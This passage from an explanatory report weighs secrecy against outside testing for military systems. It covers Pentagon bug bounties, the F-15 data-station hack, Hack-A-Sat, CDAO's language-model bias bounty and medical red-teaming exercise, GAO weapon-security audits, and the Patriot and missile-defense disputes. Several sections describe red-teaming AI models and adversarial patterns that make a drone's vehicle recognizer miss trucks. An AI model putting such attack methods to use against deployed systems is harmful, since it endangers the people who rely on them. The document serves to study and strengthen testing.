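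Even a successful repair may take a long time to reach the field. Evtimov and colleagues found that engineers often cannot simply swap in a new version of a model because other software expects its outputs to follow a particular pattern, so known vulnerabilities may persist for long periods. They recommend leaving the main model unchanged and adding separate defenses around it that engineers can update more quickly. They also warn that attackers adapt to retraining, so defenders must keep responding to new attacks.

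They also found that many vulnerabilities came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Programmers can repair such code, so the lessons from ciphers and software apply to it directly. If outsiders find that the drone drops a box whenever two models disagree, the army can remove that flaw by correcting the rule.

Anderson's formula needs a correction for incomplete repairs when it is applied to the network itself. If retraining removes only a small part of what testers find, 8,000 hours of outside testing might count as only a few hundred. If a repair reopens old flaws, those hours could count as zero. Publishing the weights would still give the enemy the full benefit of λ. Unless the enemy already has the weights, releasing them is therefore much harder to justify than releasing a cipher's design.

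### What testing is worth without a repair

Even when an army cannot fix a recognizer, testers' findings can still change how the army uses it. Hall and colleagues cite the anonymization of personal data as a precedent. Around the 2000s, organizations published medical, film-rating and search records after removing people's names, and researchers repeatedly showed that they could still identify the people. Nobody found a perfect method of anonymization, but the attacks made organizations less willing to publish such data and led researchers to develop methods with more precise guarantees for narrower purposes.

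The drone's manual could similarly be honest about the limits on its use. It could tell operators that the enemy may be on a road even when the screen shows nothing, if the enemy has had time to prepare, or that they must check the raw video before declaring an area clear. The complete list of limits that Hall and colleagues recommend would also show the enemy what to exploit. Evtimov and colleagues propose a shared public database of failures, which has the same drawback for weapons. Such lists belong in Swire's information-sharing category and should be shared only with operators and allies.

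Test results can also show where the drone needs a backup. Evtimov and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensors and cross-checking several models. If a pattern hides a truck from the camera 60% of the time and a heat sensor misses the truck 10% of the time, both miss it only 6% of the time, provided the two failures are independent. They may not stay independent, because an enemy who knows about the heat sensor will try to defeat it too, but the enemy then has to hide the engine's heat as well as paint the roof. Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that physical attacks on video tend to work in some frames and fail in others, so a label that flickers between "truck" and nothing could serve as a warning.

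Sometimes the army should not field the recognizer, or should use it only where enemies have little chance to interfere, such as in sorting old footage. The army can make that decision cheaply before it buys a thousand drones. It needs strong tests to do so, because a recognizer that withstands only weak attacks will pass weak tests and look safe enough to buy.

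## What have Defense Department bug bounties found, and what were they allowed to test?

The Defense Department has let outsiders attack some of its systems since 2016, and they have reported tens of thousands of flaws. Nearly all were in websites and other systems that anyone could reach over the internet. A few vetted groups tested systems more closely related to weapons, including seven hackers who took apart a device from a fighter jet in 2019. Outsiders have also tested language models for the department. But there seems to be no public record of a bounty on an AI model that armed forces were using to find targets or conduct surveillance.

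### Hack the Pentagon

The Defense Department was spending billions of dollars a year on information security before it tried a bug bounty, a method Google, Facebook and Microsoft already used. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* describes the department's first, Hack the Pentagon, which ran from April 18, 2016, into May. Hackers could attack only a limited set of public websites. Digital Trends' *Department of Defense officially launches ‘Hack the Pentagon’ program* reports that the rules excluded private systems that might hold sensitive data.

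HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for technology firms, received the reports and hired another firm to do background checks. Using a middleman also reassured hackers who feared the department wanted their names for a database. About 1,400 people registered, and about 250 of them sent in at least one report. The department accepted 138 flaws as valid and distinct. Its earlier penetration tests, in which paid professionals try to break in, had missed all of them.

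The contract cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers, so each of the 138 valid flaws cost less than $1,100. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. That comparison is weak because nobody ran such an audit on the same websites to compare the findings. The contract price also seems to leave out the pay of the staff who made the repairs. A team stood ready to fix flaws as the reports came in, and the department said it had repaired them all within about a month of the bounty's end.

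Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, argued for more bounties in a June 2016 essay that Harvard's Belfer Center republished. He wrote that the department often defaulted to "security through obscurity", with good reason for many networks, but he thought more "friendly eyes" on some systems would find more gaps. The hackers had also taken on some of the searching, which left the department's own specialists more time for repairs. One of the successful hackers was a high school student who lived near the Pentagon, someone a contractor would have been unlikely to hire.

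Websites were the easiest place to try a bug bounty, because inviting people to test them revealed no secrets. Foreign intelligence services could already probe the same pages, so the bounty added friendly searchers and barely helped the enemy. Letting strangers query the drone's vehicle recognizer is riskier, because it might reveal something the enemy could not otherwise learn.

### A permanent channel for reports

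Carter also noted that people who found a flaw in a military system had no official way to report it and sometimes faced legal obstacles. That November, the department opened a vulnerability disclosure program that legally protects finders who follow its rules. According to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Overview*, the program expanded in January 2021 from public-facing websites to all of the department's publicly accessible information systems.

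A finder sends a report to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, whose staff check it and pass it to the system's owner, who makes the repair. Since 2018 the center has used software to track each report through these steps, according to its announcement of its 50,000th report. Finders may not publish the details without the department's written permission. The public instead gets a monthly bulletin with totals, the most common kinds of flaw, and short descriptions of one or two cases that do not identify the system.

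These cases mostly involve data left exposed. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026) reports that hackers searched internet archives and found old database files that might have contained personal information in plain text. April's researcher of the month found an unprotected interface that gave out user names and scrambled passwords, some belonging to administrators.

By the end of April 2026, 5,749 people had reported 59,698 vulnerabilities since the launch, and the center had processed 33,086 actionable reports, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026). The February totals were 58,981 and 31,835. In two months the actionable total rose by 1,251 while reported vulnerabilities rose by only 717, so the center probably reclassified older reports or worked through a backlog. It also seems to have revised its count of researchers, which was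 7,613 in *Bug Bytes July 2025* (2025). These rough figures suggest that a little over half of reports are actionable.

Hackers reported about 325 new vulnerabilities a month between July 2025 and April 2026, compared with an average of roughly 525 a month since the launch. Anderson's formula predicts a decline like this as people keep searching the same systems, so the drop may be good news. It could also mean that fewer people are looking. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many hours the hackers spent, and the department's systems also keep changing.

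The center also accepts reports about defense contractors that volunteer. In a 12-month pilot, hackers sent 1,019 reports on the public-facing systems of small and medium-sized companies, and the companies and the center fixed more than 400 live problems. The center estimated that this saved taxpayers $61 million, though that figure depends on guesses about attacks that never happened. The center's *Myte Byte* (2025) lists 128 successful repairs and 29 unsuccessful attempts for 2025, so nearly one attempt in five failed, mostly on problems much simpler than those in a neural network.

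The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists weapons systems among what the disclosure program helps to harden. The program covers only what the public can reach, so it can help weapons systems only in limited ways. Someone could report a vulnerability in a website that stores a missile's repair manuals, but not one in a guidance computer with no internet connection.

### Private bounties on internal systems

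The Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon team of technologists on short tours from industry, ran the bounties in their early years. It soon began opening more sensitive systems to small groups of vetted hackers who signed nondisclosure agreements. Marks (2019), in *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet*, reported about a dozen of these private bounties. ITPro's *US launches “Hack the Army 3.0” bug bounty program* later reported 10 private bounties on sensitive internal systems and 14 public ones on websites and applications.

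Little has been published about what bounties found in systems behind the department's public websites. In Hack the Proxy, hackers attacked the proxies, virtual private networks and virtual desktops that connect users to military networks. They found 31 flaws, one critical and nine of high severity, according to HSToday's *Cyber Command’s Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities*. The organizers did not immediately explain what those labels meant. Another round was to cover the control systems of military buildings, SecurityWeek's *Hack the Pentagon 3.0 Bug Bounty Program* reported before it began. Later, *Continuous Bounty* (2023), from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's AI hub, which had absorbed the Defense Digital Service, announced a year-long bounty for invited researchers that returned to public-facing websites. Its most useful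 new feature was an arrangement to send hackers to search all the department's public systems for one particular critical flaw in under 72 hours.

The Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* describes a process in which a bounty started when a system's owner wrote in to request one. Owners who expected embarrassing results could choose not to ask. The systems opened to hackers may therefore have been in better condition than the rest, or at least have had owners more willing to repair them.

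The Defense Digital Service no longer exists. The Cyber Crime Center took over Hack the Pentagon and has requested money for it in the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

### The F-15 data station

In August 2019, seven vetted hackers tested the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, a metal box costing about $20,000 that collects video and sensor data while an F-15 fighter is in flight. Synack, a company that sells security testing to the Pentagon, brought the hackers to a Las Vegas hotel suite during Def Con, a large annual hacking conference.

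The same group had tested the station the previous November without touching it. This time they could open it, and they dismantled five stations over two days. They loaded malicious software and attacked the hardware with pliers and screwdrivers. Physical access let them act as an enemy who had infiltrated one of the many component suppliers. It also let them advise the Air Force on hardware choices that made digital attacks easier.

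The hackers found flaws that would have let an attacker shut the station down completely. Some were flaws from the November test that the Air Force had tried and failed to repair. Will Roper, who ran the Air Force's weapons buying, told Marks that the hackers got back in "through the back doors they already knew were open". The Defense Digital Service had never before offered the same system to hackers twice, so it had not followed any of its earlier private bounties with a second one to check whether the repairs worked.

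Roper had expected results about this bad, and he blamed decades in which the Air Force put time, cost and efficiency ahead of cybersecurity. But the hackers' route surprised him. In December he said they had come in through ports and functions that were already in suppliers' components and that nobody had switched off, rather than by breaking the things the Air Force tells companies to design (Pomerleau, 2019). Defense companies assemble parts from many suppliers without requiring a list of the code that runs on each part. Roper said this was because the Air Force had never told them to require one. He wanted future contracts to include measurable rules, such as disabling particular ports and handing over embedded code where possible.

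Insiders who test a device against its specification will not find functions that the specification leaves out. The hackers found such functions because they studied the device itself and ignored what it was supposed to contain. The F-15 test is therefore better evidence for outside testing than the 138 website flaws. It is also a reason to give testers more access, since opening the device let the hackers attack it as a corrupt supplier would.

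Seven people found serious flaws in two long days, or perhaps 150 hours of work, on top of whatever they had learned in November. In Anderson's model, testers find serious flaws that quickly only when few capable people have searched before them. The two tests might also have given a rough value for the difficulty factor λ, because the same people attacked the same device with and without opening it. Estimating λ would require the number of flaws and hours from each test, and neither seems to be public. It is also unclear what the test cost and whether the second round of repairs worked.

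The station records data and does not steer the aircraft or aim its weapons. Roper wanted to bring vetted hackers to an air base in Nevada the next year to look for flaws in every digital system of a plane and for ways to get from one system to another. It is unclear whether this happened. Roper said one obstacle was that some companies own the software in the systems they sell to the Air Force and refuse to let it open that software to outside testers. Most of what the public knows about flaws in complete weapons comes from government audits rather than bug bounties.

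### Hack-A-Sat

Roper also hoped to let hackers test the ground controls of a working military satellite. The Air Force and Space Force later held four contests called Hack-A-Sat, in which the targets were mostly stand-ins. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet (2022), the first contest used satellite hardware on the ground, with one indirect challenge in orbit. In the second, teams attacked each other's ground models while defending their own. The third used a digital copy of Moonlighter, a satellite the organizers were building for the contests.

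The fourth contest targeted Moonlighter itself. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force’s first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) reported that more than 700 teams entered the qualifying round in April 2023 and five reached the final that August. The finalists faced two challenges on the ground and seven in orbit. In one, they had to make the satellite photograph a place of their choice and send the picture down. In another, they had to get around a block that stopped it from photographing certain places. An Italian team won $50,000, a mostly Polish team $30,000, and an American and British team $20,000.

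Foreigners could take part because the contest exposed nothing secret. Moonlighter was about the size of a toaster, and its builders gave it no propulsion as a safety measure, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Hack-A-Sat’s Moonlighter satellite deploys to low Earth orbit*. The organizers of Hack-A-Sat call it a sandbox. In contests of this type, organizers hide strings of text in programs they have deliberately made vulnerable, and teams score by retrieving them. A team that gets past the photography block has shown great skill, and its methods may help designers of later satellites, but its success is not evidence that any military satellite has the same flaw.

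### Bounties on AI

In December 2023 Congress ordered CDAO to develop a bug bounty for AI within 180 days, but *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E* (2023), the relevant part of that year's defense act, lets the office decide whether to run it. The program covers only generative models trained on broad sets of unlabeled data, such as those behind chatbots. This excludes the drone's recognizer, which generates nothing and learned from labeled pictures of vehicles. Where appropriate, the department's contracts must allow for participation in the bounty, which could help with the obstacle Roper described, but only for generative models.

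CDAO's first AI bounty opened on January 29, 2024, and ran for about a month. It offered $24,000 in total for examples of bias in a language model, as Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported. The rules defined bias in legal terms, as output that disproportionately affects a federally protected group. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, scored the entries.

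*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the first-place winner, who writes as securingdev, gives the most detailed account. Entrants used a chat window to give an open-source model imaginary but plausible military tasks, such as choosing officer candidates from a list, and reported any answer that favored or harmed a protected group. The first 35 people with five valid findings advanced to a second round, where most of the prize money went to the top three. If all 35 places were filled, the judges accepted at least 175 findings in the first round.

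The judges had trouble deciding what to accept. They had no established categories for such findings and no clear rule for telling a biased answer from an unbiased one. They rejected some reports because the model had hedged with words like "might" or "likely", and others because the client did not consider the answer biased. When the winner asked Bugcrowd to correct the priority of about a dozen accepted findings, the company marked them "not applicable" instead. ConductorAI then changed some of the rules between rounds. The winner submitted 150 findings but does not say how many were ultimately accepted.

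One of the winner's arguments shows why judging was hard. In some tests, the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and the winner put the odds of this happening by chance below 0.06%. If every choice were random, the odds would be far smaller, about one in a billion. But a model given the same prompt ten times will often give the same answer each time, whether or not it is biased. To demonstrate bias, a tester has to change only the candidates' sex or age and see whether the choice changes. The winner says they did vary one factor at a time, and those tests are the stronger evidence.

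CDAO promised a second round. The department later mentioned a spring 2024 exercise with a financial bounty, which may have been that second round or the first one, dated imprecisely.

For its next exercise, CDAO recruited more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts as volunteers to test three popular language models on summarizing patients' notes and answering medical questions. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. The volunteers used fictional patients, and the organizers hid the models' names so that reputations would not influence anyone, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*.

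The department announced in January 2025 that the exercise had produced over 800 "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases", or about four per volunteer. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces this wording. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, omitted the word "potential" and began an article by saying that the exercise had identified more than 800 vulnerabilities. No figure for confirmed flaws seems to be public. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic biases but would say little more.

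The department planned to turn the findings into standard test sets for future products and to write a guide for other offices that want to run similar exercises. A good test set could be more useful than 800 separate reports because the department can reuse it on every new model. Repairing the tested models was not really the aim, and because their names remain secret, outsiders cannot check whether the companies behind them have fixed anything.

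No bounty on military AI seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026, though the department may have run private ones, which it does not have to announce. Congress asked for a report on threats to the department's AI, and on its protections, by August 31, 2026, according to a summary of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). SABER, the Pentagon's red-team program for battlefield AI, uses selected teams instead of a bounty.

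### What this implies for a targeting model

Outsiders have attacked military equipment in service, and they have attacked AI models, but the public record apparently contains no case of them attacking an AI model in military service, such as the drone's recognizer.

| Program | Target | In military service? | What counted as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | Public websites | Yes | A valid flaw nobody else had reported |
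| Disclosure program | Publicly accessible systems | Yes | A flaw the owner can act on |
| Hack the Proxy | Network gateways and virtual desktops | Yes | A flaw, graded by severity |
| F-15 test, 2019 | Data station, removed from the aircraft | Yes | Any way to break in or disable it |
| Hack-A-Sat 4, 2023 | Moonlighter | No, built for hacking | Completing a set challenge |
| Language model bounty, 2024 | Open-source chatbot | No, imaginary tasks | An answer with legally defined bias |
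| Medical exercise | Three chatbots | No, fictional patients | A potential vulnerability or bias |

The results carry over well to the ordinary equipment around the recognizer. The drone also has cameras, storage, a radio link and parts from many suppliers, much like the F-15's data station. An enemy who can shut off the video does not need to fool the recognizer by painting something on a truck. An army should expect vetted hackers to find serious flaws in this equipment within days if nobody like them has examined it before. Programmers can repair most of the flaws, though the Air Force's experience suggests that the army should bring the same hackers back to check the repairs.

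Submissions against the recognizer itself would be even harder to judge than those against the chatbots. If the recognizer misses 10% of trucks under ordinary conditions, someone who submits 1,000 photographs of unaltered trucks will get about 100 misses without attacking anything. The judges would therefore have to pay for patterns that reliably cause misses, not for single pictures. They might print each submitted pattern, photograph it on trucks 50 times, and pay only if the recognizer misses the truck in at least 30 of the photographs. An ineffective pattern would produce about five misses, and the chance of it reaching 30 by luck is practically zero.

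Judges also need to identify duplicate reports. When two people report the same hole in a website, a programmer can see that one fix resolves both reports. This is harder with a recognizer, because two patterns that look nothing alike may exploit the same weakness. Judges could retrain the recognizer against the first pattern and check whether the second still works, but that would make judging slow and expensive.

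Paying for each flaw could become impractical with a neural network. The department paid under $1,100 apiece for 138 website flaws and could reasonably hope that each repair left fewer to find. But a tester with the recognizer's weights could keep generating new patterns automatically, and retraining against some of them would probably leave many others effective. A fixed fee, or a prize for the pattern that hides the most trucks, would work better. Hack-A-Sat similarly awarded prizes to the best teams instead of paying for each flaw.

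## What flaws has secrecy left hidden or unfixed in weapons?

Secrecy can leave a flaw in a weapon in three ways. Fewer people look for it, the rules may bar those who find it from warning other programs, and officials who know about it face little outside pressure to fix it. These effects are hard to measure because much of the evidence is classified. The public record consists mainly of audits for Congress, a few long disputes between officials and critics, and lawsuits that courts dismissed to protect secrets.

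The American Mark 14 torpedo of the Second World War suffered because too few people had examined it. The Navy kept its magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship's hull, secret from most submarine crews until shortly before the war, and had hardly tested it with live warheads. In combat, torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep, exploded early, or failed to explode on a direct hit. The Navy's ordnance bureau blamed the crews, and repairing all three faults took until the fall of 1943. The expense of torpedoes also contributed, because it made the Navy reluctant to use them up in tests.

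### An hour to get in, a day to take control

The broadest public evidence about modern weapons comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors read reports of security tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major programs. Nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have let an enemy defeat a mission.

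A two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found commercial software that still had its default password, which they looked up on the internet. One team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal.

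The testers mostly used simple methods, and one team had only 41 hours to test its system. Officials told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years on the same system. GAO therefore concluded that the known flaws were probably a small fraction of the total.

GAO also warned that its examples came from particular systems and did not describe every weapon. One system, for instance, kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access. The weapons were still in development, so their builders could repair them before fielding. GAO did not name the weapons, which denied enemies a list of targets but left the public unable to find out whether the builders made the repairs.

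Some programs left flaws unfixed after assessments had found them. One program had corrected only 1 of 20 such flaws when it was retested, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed contractor error. Another team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified. Flaws in the F-15's data station also remained after repairs. GAO gave no overall repair rate, so these examples do not show how common the problem was.

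Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Some cited the security controls they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because testers received more information than an enemy would have. Test organizations and the NSA disagreed, since an enemy does not have a tester's limits on time and money. Anderson's model supports them. With a difficulty factor of 5, testers who have the design can do in 41 hours what would take 205 hours without it, and those 205 hours, about five working weeks, are still much less than a serious enemy would spend.

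GAO did not blame secrecy for most of these problems. Until about 2014, the Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of weapons, and many programs started without any high-level requirement for it. Publicly known flaws can also go unfixed. In 2017, attackers stole personal data on more than 145 million people from the credit company Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been public for about two months.

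In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that parts of the department still did not consistently fix flaws that its own red teams had found. In 2021 GAO found that programs were running more security tests, but that three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the government signed them.

### Warnings that cannot reach other programs

Classification more clearly limited who could learn from a flaw. In 2018 the Pentagon had no department-wide guide for classifying cybersecurity information, and officials typically classified flaws in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher. The officials responsible for assessing flaws across the department told GAO they could not share specific findings with other programs. Staff on one program could not learn about flaws in the many other systems their weapon was connected to. Some operators and network defenders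 lacked the clearances to read about threats to their own equipment, and some Navy ships had nowhere to store the classified documents.

Experts told GAO that designers could repeat a mistake from an older weapon in a new one because they did not know it had caused trouble. If two drones use recognizers trained from the same public model, a pattern that fools one may well fool the other. The second drone's program cannot prepare for that pattern if the first program's finding is in a classified compartment that the second program's staff cannot access.

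GAO accepted that this secrecy had a purpose. The fewer people who know about a flaw, the less likely an enemy is to learn of it, and foreign spies had repeatedly broken into defense contractors' networks.

### How many missiles did the Patriot stop?

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and American forces tried to stop them with Patriot missiles. In February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The Army lowered its estimates of success to about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, and in April 1992 lowered them again to about 70% and 40%.

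Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons expert at MIT, and his colleague George Lewis did not have the Army's classified data, so they studied public video, largely from television news. They compared where each Patriot exploded with the Scud's path, and looked for an explosion on the ground afterwards. They found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead. Postol told Congress that the true success rate could be well below 10%, possibly zero.

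The Army and the Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, objected that ordinary video, at 30 frames per second, was too slow. A Scud falling at 2 kilometers per second moves almost 70 meters between frames, so a camera could miss the moment when a Patriot damaged it. They also said the clips were not a representative sample. Lewis and Postol replied that many Patriots had missed by hundreds of meters and that the ground explosions were visible at any frame rate. A panel of physicists reviewed the argument in 1999 and judged the video method sound.

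GAO audited the Army's evidence in 1992 and concluded that nobody had the data to determine how well the Patriot had performed. The Army had high confidence that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead in about a quarter of the engagements, but the strongest kind of evidence supported only about 9%. The lack of such evidence for the other 91% did not prove that they had failed.

Secrecy made the official figures harder to check, and the government also used it against Postol. After he published a critical article in early 1992, security officials told him it contained classified information and that he should not discuss it. But the question was hard to settle mainly because American crews had recorded very little data. They had avoided attaching recorders for fear of shutting the system down.

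Israeli crews used recorders on their Patriot systems and found a serious software flaw. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about 0.34 seconds, enough to make the radar look for a Scud 687 meters from the right place. Israel warned the Americans on February 11, and the Army had a repair ready within days. The Army also told its crews that very long running times could cause trouble, but did not say how long was too long. On February 25, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery there had been running for about 100 hours. The repaired software arrived the next day. The failure seems to have come more from slow delivery and a vague warning than from classification, but it shows what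 can happen when a finding does not reach the people who need it.

### Software that had to find the warhead

Postol's next dispute was over software that did a similar job to the drone's recognizer. In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing an interceptor that would have to tell an enemy warhead from decoys in space. Boeing supplied an infrared sensor, and another contractor, TRW, wrote the software. The software measured features of each object's infrared signal, compared them with those expected of warheads and decoys, and ranked the objects by how likely they were to be the warhead.

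On June 24, 1997, a rocket carried the sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys. Neither the interceptor nor the software was on the flight, as a correction to The Tech's *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007) noted. TRW later ran the software on the recorded signals and reported that it had ranked the mock warhead first.

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. The sensor did not cool properly, its power supply was noisy, and its rate of false detections was more than 200 times the limit Boeing had set. The contractors described these problems in an August 1997 report, but its summary still called the sensor's performance "excellent". They first stated in writing in April 1998 that TRW's result relied on only about a third of the signals. Project officials said they had heard this in a meeting in August 1997, but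 nobody could produce a record of it. GAO found that the reports, taken together, had given the project office the key facts.

In February 1996, before the flight, TRW engineer Nira Schwartz told the company that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features it was supposed to, and demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud cases on the government's behalf, and later added claims that TRW had misrepresented the main software and the flight results.

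Two groups then evaluated the software for the government. Nichols Research, a contractor that already worked for the project office, found that it met Boeing's requirements in 45 of 48 simulated attacks. But the simulated decoys were simple, and the engineers had told the software exactly how every object would look. Nichols did not test the software on the flight data. A Pentagon criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the missile defense office asked for a second review by five scientists from government-funded research centers, two of them from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They judged the software well designed but "fragile", because its performance could fall sharply if objects did not look as expected. An AI system that recognizes vehicles has much the same weakness if it was trained on the wrong ones.

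The five scientists worked with signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed. GAO concluded that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight.

In May 2000, Postol wrote to the White House that the flight data contained no differences the sensor could use to tell the warhead from the decoys. He accused the missile defense office and its contractors of tampering with the data and the analysis to hide this. His evidence included a draft of the five scientists' report, in which the investigator had blacked out what seemed secret. According to *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006), the missile defense agency ruled that the investigator had no authority to release the draft and had missed some secrets, so it classified the blacked-out version too. Security officials asked MIT to collect copies, although many of the documents were already on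 the web.

Postol's criticism was also less reliable because he was working from an incomplete document. The FBI found no crime and attributed some of the discrepancies he had reported to the missing passages. Postol had argued that one analysis must be wrong because it reported a regular oscillation in a signal that he said had none. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, reviewed the sensor data for the Pentagon and found the oscillation, although it was not obvious in the graphs Postol apparently had.

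Postol also accused the scientists' report of fraud, and MIT asked a professor with a clearance to look into it. The professor's 2002 inquiry left six questions open. MIT then chose outside investigators who also held clearances, but in May 2003 the agency refused to show them the documents. It said the investigators had no need to know because their work was not "essential" to a classified program, and that GAO and the FBI had already ruled out fraud. MIT replied that neither had addressed the six questions. The Pentagon's own investigation did not begin until February 2006. By then memories had faded and one important participant had died.

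Godfrey found no research misconduct, but concluded that the scientists should have discussed the sensor's problems. Officials had claimed that the flight showed the software could pick out the warhead. Godfrey wrote that these claims "seem overly broad" and that the data did not fully support them.

Part of the technical argument was about data the scientists had not analyzed. They had used 17 seconds of data, and some critics said that up to 11 more were usable and would have made the software choose a decoy. Godfrey's review found about 7 usable seconds. The software still ranked the mock warhead first in those seconds, although the probability it gave to one decoy rose significantly near the end.

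Officials and critics now agree on several facts that the first reports played down, including the faulty sensor and the selected data. No official inquiry found fraud, but Postol alleged misconduct in The Tech (2008). A GAO investigator also accused the agency of suppressing evidence, which GAO denied. No public evaluation has shown what the software would have done with all the raw data. That gap matters less now because Boeing chose a rival interceptor from Raytheon before the first attempt to hit a target. The Pentagon and its contractors called GAO's findings irrelevant for that reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*.

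### Lawsuits that courts could not hear

Schwartz's case ended without a ruling on whether her claims were true. In January 2003 the Pentagon invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. The government feared that a trial would expose how its systems tell warheads from decoys, which would help an enemy design better decoys. The court dismissed the suit in February. Two members of Congress had objected, and the Office of Congressman Howard Berman's *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003) pointed out that GAO had examined many of the same allegations in an unclassified report, so a court could probably hear at least some of them. The Ninth Circuit's *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005) upheld the dismissal of her similar suit against Raytheon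 because she had not shown that the parties could argue it without secrets.

Courts have also dismissed lawsuits over deaths because of secrecy. In 1991 an appeals court rejected a suit over a missile defense system that had failed to protect a Navy frigate. In April 2003 a Patriot missile shot down an American fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His widow sued Raytheon, alleging that the company knew the system misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. The Army claimed that the software that identified radar targets was secret.

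Raytheon argued that the Army had known and accepted the Patriot's limits, and that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. Judge Stearns (2008), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information. But he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself without revealing secrets, so he dismissed the suit.

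The Army did have warnings about a related problem. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, published a summary of its review of the Patriot's performance in Iraq. The panel found that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had worked poorly, that many training exercises had already shown this, and that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Insiders already knew about the flaw, so more searching would not have helped. A public trial might have pressured the Army or Raytheon to fix it, though a settlement could also have ended the case without any change to the weapon.

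### A smaller test office and a complaint about secrecy

When courts and the public cannot examine a weapon, independent testers inside the government matter more. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check the armed services' tests and report directly to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, and the office keeps its legal duties, but it has fewer people to check the results.

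The office could recommend repairs and better tests but could not always get them done in time. In 2000 it made 50 recommendations for testing defenses against long-range missiles. A later GAO audit, *Missile Defense*, found that many of them would still be unfinished when the program began fielding the system in 2004.

In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that incorrect classifications were slowing innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to Lawrence. An earlier Air Force notice had described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an AI system to help make classification decisions.

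This agrees with what officials told GAO eight years earlier, but the remedy may not reduce secrecy about weapon flaws. An AI system that applies the current rules more consistently will still classify a serious flaw, because the rules call for it. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification, but warned that it could also spread mistakes faster and that an enemy might work out a secret by combining several harmless-looking releases.

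### Have enemies used published flaws?

The case for secrecy is strongest when repairs are slow. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install software repairs within 21 days of their release, but that fully testing one could take months. Some weapons can receive these repairs only at particular bases. If an army published a flaw before testing and installing the repair, enemies could exploit it for months.

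Cases in which an enemy demonstrably used a weapon's published flaws are harder to find. In the best-known story of a harmful disclosure, Congressman Andrew May told reporters in 1943 that Japanese depth charges exploded too shallow to hit American submarines. The admiral in charge of the Pacific submarines later estimated that the disclosure had led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 lives. But the Navy's postwar review found that the Japanese never learned how deep the newer submarines could dive, so the estimate is doubtful.

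No public evidence shows that Iraq or anyone else used Postol's work on the Patriot. This is weak reassurance, because both attacker and victim would have reasons to keep quiet, as they do when a cipher is broken.

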